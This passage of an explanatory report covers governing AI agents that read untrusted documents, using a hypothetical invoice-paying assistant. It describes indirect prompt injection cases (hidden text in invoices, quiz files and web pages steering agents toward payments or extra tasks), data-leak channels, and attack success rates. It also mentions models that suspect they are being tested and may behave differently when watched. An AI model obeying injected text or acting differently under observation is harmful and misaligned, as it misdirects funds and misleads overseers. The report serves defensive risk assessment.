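# Governance controls for AI systems that read untrusted documents and act on them

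## Why a document can steer the system that reads it

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which fragment is likely to come next, adding it, and repeating the process. Organisations use these models to summarise contracts, sort job applications and answer customers, and many have also connected them to other software. An agent is a language model connected to tools so that its output can cause actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. It acts through tool calls, which are requests for software to perform a specific action with specific values, for example "pay this supplier this amount".

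Much of what agents read comes from people the organisation does not control. Any text, image or file that such a person could have written or altered is untrusted content. It can contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The injection is indirect when the text is in content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. An attacker can do this by sending a document, without a password or access to the system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email containing text that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

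A person looking at the same document may see nothing wrong with it. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a harmless demonstration in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, had to write an answer sheet for an algebra quiz. The printed quiz had five questions, but one version of the file also held a sixth, which was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from it. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. Hidden text is already being used maliciously on the web. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). *AI Insights*, a UK government guidance series, warns that systems that are not open to the public are vulnerable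 too, and that attackers can embed instructions in images attached to emails.

### An assistant that pays invoices

In a hypothetical company, the accounts department receives 10,000 invoices a month by email. An assistant built on a language model opens each one, matches it to a purchase order and releases the payment. It has three tools, which read the mailbox, look up orders and release payments.

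If one in 1,000 of a company's 10,000 monthly invoices carries hidden instructions, such as to send the money to a different account, the company receives ten of them a month, or 120 a year. This rate is illustrative, not measured, and the true rate at a real company could be far lower or higher. The model will ignore some of the hidden instructions, so not every such invoice will lead to a theft, and testing is needed to find out how many it ignores. But the company cannot tell in advance which ten invoices carry them, so it has to treat all 10,000 as untrusted content.

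### How the text comes together

When an invoice arrives, roughly this happens:

1. Software lays down the developer's instructions, which someone wrote months ago: match each invoice to an order, pay if the amounts agree. Descriptions of the three tools go in with them.
2. The user's request follows. An employee, or a timer, asks for the day's invoices.
3. The model continues the text with a tool call to open the next email. In harmony, the format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models, the call is itself a piece of text. It contains the name of the tool, the values to use, and a marker at which the surrounding software stops the model and takes over.
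4. That software fetches the email and adds its contents to the end of everything so far, as a new message labelled with the tool's name.
5. The software runs the model again on the whole text. If the continuation is a call to release a payment, the software pays.

Before the model processes this text, software converts all of it into a single sequence of tokens, which are numbered fragments of a few characters each. The labels that identify who wrote what become tokens too. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, describes a chat formatted with roles as "still just a sequence of tokens". The developer's rules and the supplier's invoice follow one another in that sequence, and the model computes the next token from all of it.

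The labels affect the output because the model's training examples contained them, so text after a "user" label tends to get one sort of continuation and text after a "tool" label another. Two facts from the same documentation show that this is only a learned tendency. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model use quite different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. And if the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The labels are strong hints about what comes next, but no step in the computation lets the invoice's tokens inform the answer while preventing them from directing it.

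### Why the database cure does not carry over

Software engineers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites store their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site asks for a user name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name has written part of the command, and the database will execute it, even if it deletes a table.

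Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the database a command with a placeholder in it, and sends the visitor's text separately, as a value. The database engine treats that text only as a value, so if a visitor types a command as a user name, the database looks for a user with that name and finds none. The developer does not have to recognise attacks or keep a list of forbidden words, because the input cannot become an instruction whatever it contains.

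According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the security firm privately reported the flaw in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. On 11 September that year, Riley Goodside showed GPT-3 dropping a translation task because the sentence to translate contained a different instruction. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. He hoped for the same fix, an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. One GPT-3 model already had two such slots, but injection through the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that this fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

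Separate slots for commands and values help a database because its engine handles the two differently. A language model processes the contents of all its slots in the same way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several American universities and elsewhere, makes the same comparison and attributes the difficulty to the single stream of tokens, which mixes trusted and untrusted text with no separation at the source.

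### The confused deputy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison with databases is dangerous as well as imperfect, because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. The NCSC prefers an older idea from computer security.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the company's billing information.

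Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. No single line of its code was wrong. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without one for the billing file could not pass one on.

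The invoice assistant is a deputy of this sort. It has the company's authority to make payments, and it reads text from suppliers, who have no such authority. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that nobody can fully fix this weakness. Databases and other systems with injection flaws treat instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. According to the article, a language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Developers can filter out attacks, train the model to favour instructions over data, or mark which text is data, but all of these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The article therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood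 and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a product that stops it. Some risk will remain, and if a system cannot tolerate that risk, the article says the task may not be a good use for a language model.

This argument rests on how present models work, so it does not prove that nobody will ever build one with a real boundary. David C says only that the attacks "may never" be totally mitigated. But the argument does explain why Hardy's remedy has no obvious place inside the model. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate, identifiable operations, and a programmer could attach the right permission to each. A language model does not have separate lines of code for handling the supplier's wishes and the company's.

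When a system can call tools, David C advises its designers to assume that, in the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow. For the invoice assistant, that means designing as though anyone who can email an invoice can also release a payment.

He also worries about timing, because companies are now putting language models into most of their applications before adding safeguards, much as they did with databases. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

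### What ranking instructions can do

Model developers' main answer to this flaw is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. Text from the application's developer outranks text from the user, and both outrank tool results. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations containing a planted low-ranking instruction, where the correct answer was the one the model would have given without that instruction. Training the model to ignore all lower-ranking instructions would have made it useless to users, who rank below the developer, so the researchers trained it to ignore every instruction only in web pages and other tool results.

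The training makes attacks much harder, but a patient attacker can still succeed. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini with a newer form of it, in which a second model kept inventing attacks. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They then paid people to attack the trained model and revise each attempt after seeing the result. These testers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training, and made about 52 attempts per task on average. The tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so the 11.7% figure doesn't predict how often an attack hidden in an invoice would succeed.

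The rule itself is also limited to settling conflicts between instructions. As Guo and colleagues define it, each lower-ranking instruction narrows the set of acceptable responses unless that would leave none, in which case the model should disregard that instruction. If the developer never wrote an instruction about changed accounts, an invoice that asks for payment into a new account creates no conflict for the rule to settle.

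To apply the ranking, a model must identify each instruction and its source, resolve the conflict, and then act on the result in its reply or tool call. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that it can fail at any of these steps. Failures often start with identifying the source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which role it was assigning to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical text under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. Yet when the researchers ran them on text whose style and label disagreed, the detected role followed the style. Text that sounded like a user's request registered mostly as one, even when it was labeled as a tool result. The more strongly this happened, the more often attacks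 succeeded.

Better labels are one possible response. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) uses reserved markers that ordinary text cannot reproduce, so a document cannot forge them, and trains the model to follow only instructions identified by the markers. Whether the model obeys the markers still depends on training, and the hard part, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), is making such labels effective "rather than merely decorative". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation that the model itself has to maintain.

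### Three gaps around one assistant

A company that runs the invoice assistant without further thought has left three gaps, and they call for different repairs.

The mixing of data with instructions is a gap inside the model that the company cannot close, though it can choose a model with better training and limit what the model reads. Even a perfect boundary between data and instructions would leave some risk, because the assistant has to read the invoice to judge it. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent mistaking data for a command from data swaying the agent's judgement without any command. Their example is a paper containing self-praise aimed at an automated reviewer. A confident note on an invoice that the goods arrived complete and on time could have the same effect.

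An organisation has a gap in its controls when nobody is responsible for an AI assistant's outputs. Suppose the assistant marks an invoice as matched. The accounts department assumes that the developers tested the matching, and the developers assume that accounts checks the results. If a false match goes through, no named person is accountable for it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in July that complex interactions between several agents make visibility, accountability and oversight harder to maintain.

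The lack of a control layer over actions is a gap in the software around the model. In the sequence above, that software paid whenever the model wrote a call to pay. A control layer is software outside the model that allows, holds or refuses each tool call under fixed rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* bases its whole argument on such checks. It treats the model as an untrusted component, sends every security-relevant action through the checks, and lets no outside content widen the permissions. A rule that refuses payment to any account missing from the supplier register gives the same result whatever the invoice contains, because the invoice is not an input to the rule. But it would still allow a payment to a registered supplier for goods that never arrived.

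## Mapping a deployment and deciding whether to allow it

An organisation can find out how exposed a system is before it builds any defences, by writing down what the system touches. The list should cover everything the system is able to do, including things nobody intends it to do, because an attacker can use any access it has. OpenAI gives companies similar advice in its guidance on agent security: before deploying an agent, consider where it runs and what it is capable of accessing. Six questions are enough for a first pass. For the invoice assistant, the answers might look like this:

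| Question | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| What does it read? | Emails, attachments and purchase orders |
| Who can write to each source? | Anyone can send an email. Employees write the orders, but they sometimes paste suppliers' messages into the notes |
| What private data can it reach? | The whole accounts mailbox and every order, including suppliers' prices and bank details |
| What can it change? | It can release payments from the company's account |
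| Who relies on its output? | The accounts department, the cash forecast and the auditors |
| Which effects can the company undo? | It can correct a wrong match. It can recover a payment only if the bank recalls the money in time |

Working out who can write to each source takes the most effort. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents do, sorts an agent's reading tools by who can influence the data. In an email program, the contact list and the user's own drafts count as trusted, but received emails and attachments don't. Sorting whole tools can be too coarse, because a source that looks internal can contain text from outsiders. For example, a supplier's text enters the order system when an employee pastes the supplier's message into a purchase order's notes, and anyone can add text to a customer database that has a public sign-up form.

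The list of sources also has to be complete, because protecting one source does not protect the others. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that signing an agent's stored memory lets software detect forged memory entries but not forged tool results.

It is also easy to miss ways data can leave the system. A tool can leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Opening one of these seemingly harmless emails could send data to an outside website.

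The answers change over time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can approve payments and modify contracts. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The company should therefore revisit the six questions whenever someone adds a tool or starts using the output for something new.

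Whether an effect is reversible depends partly on speed. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* mentions an agent that wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. No one can step in that quickly, so the company has to set up a means of recovery beforehand. It also has to notice the problem in time. If a bank will recall a payment only within a day, checking the accounts once a month is too infrequent to rely on a recall.

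### Three screening rules

Three rules help reviewers use the inventory to decide whether to allow a deployment. Each checks for dangerous combinations of access, and none requires an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (June 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put an instruction in the content that makes the model fetch the private data and send it out through the external channel. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, even if the model obeys the attacker completely. Willison doesn't trust filters to prevent it. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security because attackers will look for the attacks that get through.

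The external channel is usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI did roughly this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests, though OpenAI warns that injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer. An organisation can also prevent the trifecta automatically. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses a fictional company as its test case. If an agent there would have permission both to read the database and to send external email or web requests, software removes the external permission.

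Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Its name and form come partly from a guideline for programmers of the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates to 2019. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
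- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a record or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to anything sensitive, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

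Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) welcomed the addition of state changes, because his own trifecta covered only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts, even one that holds no private data. An agent without such access can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The result of the test therefore depends on what a company calls sensitive, and a company that thinks only of confidential information could overlook a payment system.

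The privilege-drop rule is a blunt answer to the confused deputy problem. While a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A company would not let a random outsider use its privileged tools, so it should not let a model use them while the model is reading that outsider's email. The rule came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C recommends it for its simplicity.

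### Applying the rules to the invoices

The invoice assistant reads untrusted content and can access private data, but it has no tool for sending messages. The only obvious way it could leak data is through the payment reference, which the recipient of the money can read. If ordinary software fills in that reference with the invoice number, the assistant has practically no way to leak data and passes the trifecta test, although a hidden instruction could still make it pay a thief.

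The assistant fails the Rule of Two because it reads untrustworthy invoices, has access to a sensitive payment system, and changes state when it releases a payment. Meta's worked examples suggest three fixes. The company could accept invoices only from trusted senders, but a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox, and some suppliers are dishonest. It could run the assistant in a test environment, which would work for a trial but would not pay real invoices. Or the assistant could prepare payments for a person to release, much as Meta's hypothetical travel assistant asks for confirmation before booking or paying a deposit. At 10,000 invoices a month, that means almost 500 approvals per working day, and Meta warns that people may confirm blindly.

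The privilege-drop rule is stricter still. A supplier may send an invoice and perhaps ask when the money will arrive, but it may not release a payment or look at a competitor's prices. So while the assistant is reading that supplier's invoice, it should have no payment tool and should see only that supplier's orders. Under the Rule of Two, the assistant could have kept its access to everyone's orders if a person released the payments.

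A drawback of this strictness is that the company needs to know who wrote the text. A forwarded email thread may have five authors, and on a cautious reading of the rule, the model gets only the privileges that all five share. An agent that reads the open web would have almost no privileges.

A system can pass both the trifecta and the Rule of Two and still be a bad idea. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, in which a candidate hides text telling the model to approve the application. If the system only displays a score, it passes both tests because it has no external channel and changes nothing. The hidden text may still affect who gets an interview. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response or an agent's ordinary mistakes. The inventory question about who relies on the output does reveal this problem.

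### Four outcomes

Once the inventory and tests are done, the organisation can refuse the deployment, make it read-only, let it act within limits, or let it act freely. Unless the deployment is refused, someone has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after all controls are in place. The six agencies tell organisations to define risk ownership in their policies. A workable policy is to require approval from someone who already has the authority to accept a loss as large as the deployment could cause.

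An organisation is right to refuse a deployment when it could not bear the worst case and has no way to reduce it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent not ready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. Refusal is also right when something simpler would work. For example, if most suppliers are willing to enter their invoices in a form with fixed fields, ordinary software can match them to orders without a language model. The agencies also suggest asking whether a low-value process needs to exist at all.

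A read-only system can read and report, but it cannot change anything or contact anyone outside. This suits tasks where a person can check the answer against the source, or where a wrong answer does little harm. The NCSC takes a similar approach to automating cyber defence. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the actions the NCSC rates lowest in risk often involve advising a human instead of affecting a system directly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, adds that more research is needed to prove that such actions really are low-risk. The decision owner, the named person who answers for a decision that the system's output shaped, should sign off. For invoices, that might be the head of accounts.

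Acting within limits makes sense when a control layer can keep every action inside fixed bounds and the company can afford the worst case within them. Suppose the software refuses any payment above $5,000 and stops after $50,000 in a day. If the company needs two days to notice a fraud and shut the assistant down, it can lose at most $100,000. Limits like these give the person signing a definite maximum loss to accept. The system owner, who answers for how the system is built, run and stopped, should propose the limits. If the owner lacks the authority to accept a $100,000 loss, the finance director should sign.

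The NCSC's interim advice from August 2026 fits this outcome. According to Professional Security's summary, *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, organisations should add safeguards wherever the consequences of failure exceed what they will tolerate, and should always be able to stop an agent immediately. The six agencies recommend starting with little access, adding more in phases, and removing it after failures.

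Letting an agent act freely, with no outside check on individual actions, is defensible if outsiders cannot write to anything it reads or if nothing it can change matters. Meta's example of the first case is an internal coding agent whose sources the company filters by author. A good test result alone is not enough. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports no failures by eight Anthropic models in 14,613 trials, but its tests could not show whether the models were resisting forged instructions or were just reluctant to call tools. The paper concludes that consequential actions need authorisation from outside the model, whatever the measured failure rate. Because nothing limits the potential loss, a senior executive should sign off on any decision to let an agent act freely.

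### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six agencies would rule out many of these deployments. Their guidance, which Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* dates to 1 May 2026, says organisations should use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps that sentence. The agencies reason that because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. Taken literally, the restriction excludes the invoice assistant, which handles bank details and moves money.

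The guidance is less strict in its details, however. It recommends that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and a person's approval, advice that an organisation would never need if it kept its agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies also want organisations to classify individual actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. These can vary within a single task, such as processing an invoice, where a mistake in matching the invoice to an order is easy to correct but a mistaken payment is not.

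The main objection is that the forbidden combination is what makes agents useful. An August 2026 article in SC Media, written by a practitioner at the security company Sophos, argues that people want an agent to read their data, understand outside context and take action, which requires all three properties. The author calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says that pilots fail when companies constrain agents too much. The article gives no figures on failed pilots, but Meta concedes that some sought-after uses are hard to fit into its rule, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes another example, an agent that looks up newly reported software flaws online and checks whether they affect the company's own AI training code. This agent may need web access while also being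 able to reach valuable model files.

The objection is weaker for the invoice assistant, because the company can divide the work. It needs a language model only to read thousands of differently formatted documents. Ordinary software can release the payments after checking a few extracted values against the company's own records. The whole process still takes in untrusted content and moves money, but the model has no access to the payment tool. The SC Media article reaches a similar position, advising companies to assume that attackers will compromise the model and to contain the damage with controls outside it.

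A coding agent or personal assistant is harder to divide, since its next step depends on what it has just read. Anthropic thinks better defences can make the combination acceptable in such agents. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default in most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. This mode blocks dangerous actions without asking the user about each one. An outside firm had made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he doubts that it could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of setting up a project. He is looking instead for ways to run agents productively without access to data or tools that could do harm.

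## Estimating how often hidden instructions succeed

The 720 failed attempts on auto mode are one measurement of an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or tested scenarios in which the attacker achieves the goal. The invoice company needs such a rate to estimate how many of its 120 hostile invoices a year would hijack the assistant. Most published rates come from system cards, the reports in which AI developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's cards are unusually detailed. VentureBeat noted that the card for Claude Opus 4.8, unlike other developers' cards, broke the results down by surface, which is the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a code repository or a web browser.

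### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it performed about as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that resistance improved for web pages and tools but worsened for text that staff paste in. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the same behaviour as a possible problem and recommends marking pasted text.

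The placement of untrusted text matters because the instruction hierarchy ranks a user's message above a tool result. When an employee copies a supplier's email into a chat, the supplier's words gain the higher rank, and the model has to work out from context that the employee didn't write them. Developers can cause the same problem without noticing if their software inserts each invoice into the user's message instead of returning it as a tool result. The company's system could then be more vulnerable to hidden instructions than the card suggests, even with the same model and invoices.

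A company with 10,000 invoices a month may also prefer a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. In coding and computer-use tests, it largely matched Anthropic's bigger models, even against adaptive attackers, who revise an attack after seeing how the defence responds. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate test from the security company Gray Swan, mostly when it had to operate software through a graphical interface. That weakness would affect an assistant that clicks through a supplier's web portal, but not one that reads invoices through ordinary tools.

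Another problem is that the newest models may suspect they are being tested. In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which remarked more often than earlier Claude models that they might be in a test. The company thinks this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A model that is more careful when it suspects a test might resist an injection in the laboratory but follow the same one in real use. The measured success rate would then be too low, and the test alone could not show by how much.

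### How much better models became in a year

In late 2025, Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with what it considered very strong attacks. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* explains that these were good results at the time, because rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

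The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports much lower success rates. They come from a newer Gray Swan test, built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. The test follows a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, in which people attacked agents that read outside material such as emails, documents and code. For the new test, participants looked for attacks in 28 further scenarios. In each, the attacker aimed to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked across many models.

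Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% to 43.9% of the time against three versions of OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so the method doesn't obviously favour Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro is hard to compare because the competition that supplied the attacks used it as a target. OpenAI and Google have since moved on to GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and the July ranking may not hold for them.

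The 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and the 0.2% for Opus 5 come from different tests, so comparing them could exaggerate the progress or understate it. Anthropic had dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark after several Claude models in a row scored close to the maximum. Computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface, allows a better comparison. VentureBeat reported in February that attackers with 200 attempts beat Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, and the July card also has a computer-use test with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. In that test, attackers beat Opus 4.8 in 7 scenarios without safeguards and Opus 5 in one. This is a large improvement even allowing for the small sample, though with one loss in 14, the true share for Opus 5 could still be as high as about 30%.

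A newer model doesn't always make an agent safer. Anthropic described Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including prompt injection.

### Why one model has so many rates

The July card contains separate tests for coding, computer use and browsing. This is the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with no added safeguards, when the model could reason at length before acting:

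| Surface | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 is among the most resistant models in coding but among the least resistant in a browser. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, resists attacks better than Opus 5 in two of the three rows. Some of the difference between rows comes from the attacks, since professional testers wrote the browser attacks and an automated tool called Shade produced the others. But every model in the browser row faced the same 129 environments, and the attack success rates still range from under 1% to over 30%. A buyer who is told that a model has "a 0.5% attack success rate" should ask which setting was tested. The invoice assistant doesn't quite fit any of the three rows, because it reads email through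 a tool and doesn't use a screen.

A success rate can count attempts or scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of all attempts, and at least once in 13 of the scenarios. The share of attempts is the better measure for an attacker who sends one email and gives up, while the share of scenarios is better for one who keeps trying.

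Averages can also hide large differences between scenarios. In computer use, the 0.54% attack success rate against Opus 5 amounts to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. If a company's own task resembles that scenario, the average understates the risk by a factor of about 14.

This clustering affects the usual calculation of risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.2% and *k* at 15, the formula gives about 3%, but Gray Swan's test measured 2.0%. For GPT 5.6 Sol, whose single-attempt rate was 3.1%, the formula gives 38% and the test measured 20.0%. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others, so many of the later successes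 occur in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded. The formula is still useful as a cautious estimate when only the single-attempt rate is available.

### What the zero in the browser test means

Anthropic reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. Auto mode blocks dangerous actions and also runs probes, which inspect incoming tool results for injected instructions, so an attack has to get past both layers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares this zero with the 3.7% success rate without safeguards, but the 3.7% is a share of attempts, not scenarios. Counted by scenario, attacks succeeded in 11 of 129 without safeguards and in none with auto mode on.

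The baseline in that comparison is artificial because Anthropic disabled the probes to see how the bare model behaved. Claude Cowork, the product it used for the test, always runs them, even with auto mode off, so the 11 failures occurred without a safeguard that every Cowork user has. A company that builds its own invoice assistant on the model may not have the probes, and it should plan with the figures for the bare model until it has confirmed which safeguards it is getting.

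Zero successes also don't show that the true rate is zero. If the rate were 2.3%, a tester would still have about a 5% chance (0.977^129) of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, under which the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence after *n* trials without a success. The outside firm's 720 failed attempts would give an upper limit of 0.4% if they were independent trials of one system, but the firm spread them over three models.

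It is safer to calculate the limit from the number of scenarios in the browser test than from its 1,290 trials, which would give 0.23%. Each scenario was attempted ten times, and the clustering in the other tests suggests that ten attempts at a hard scenario reveal little more than one or two do. The rule of three also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what the system will meet. Anthropic kept these environments out of training, which helps, but they are browser tasks, and the calculation can't correct for the differences between those tasks and processing invoices.

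### Attackers who adapt

The biggest reason to distrust a low attack success rate is that the attacks may have been too weak. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get around a model's rules. Earlier reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence, using methods that included automated search and reinforcement learning, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a contest with prize money defeated all 12.

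The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks. A defence can do well on those by learning to recognise them, but an attacker whose message is blocked will write a different one. The study gave its attackers plenty of time and computing power, so its 90% success rate doesn't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. It does show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

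Anthropic cites the study in the July card as a reason for using adaptive tests, but its own tests are adaptive to different degrees. The 1,130 Gray Swan attacks are a fixed set, chosen because they worked on many models. In the coding test, Shade learned to attack the same 40 scenarios on older models, and Anthropic then ran the resulting attacks on the new models. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. In the computer-use test, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. For earlier models, Anthropic had also used a live bug bounty in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up.

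Anthropic reasonably counters that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that every failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. Most attackers would get fewer than the 200 attempts per scenario. This applies less well to invoices, because a criminal can buy access to the same model, build a rough copy of an invoice assistant and practise on it without the defender noticing.

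Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has claimed to have solved prompt injection in general. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Opus 4.5, Anthropic called it "far from a solved problem", and The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted the following month that nobody may ever fully solve it. The results for Opus 5 and 5.5 are much better than any available then. They justify a lower estimate of the risk, but not a design that fails badly if the estimate is wrong.

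### From a rate to hijacked invoices

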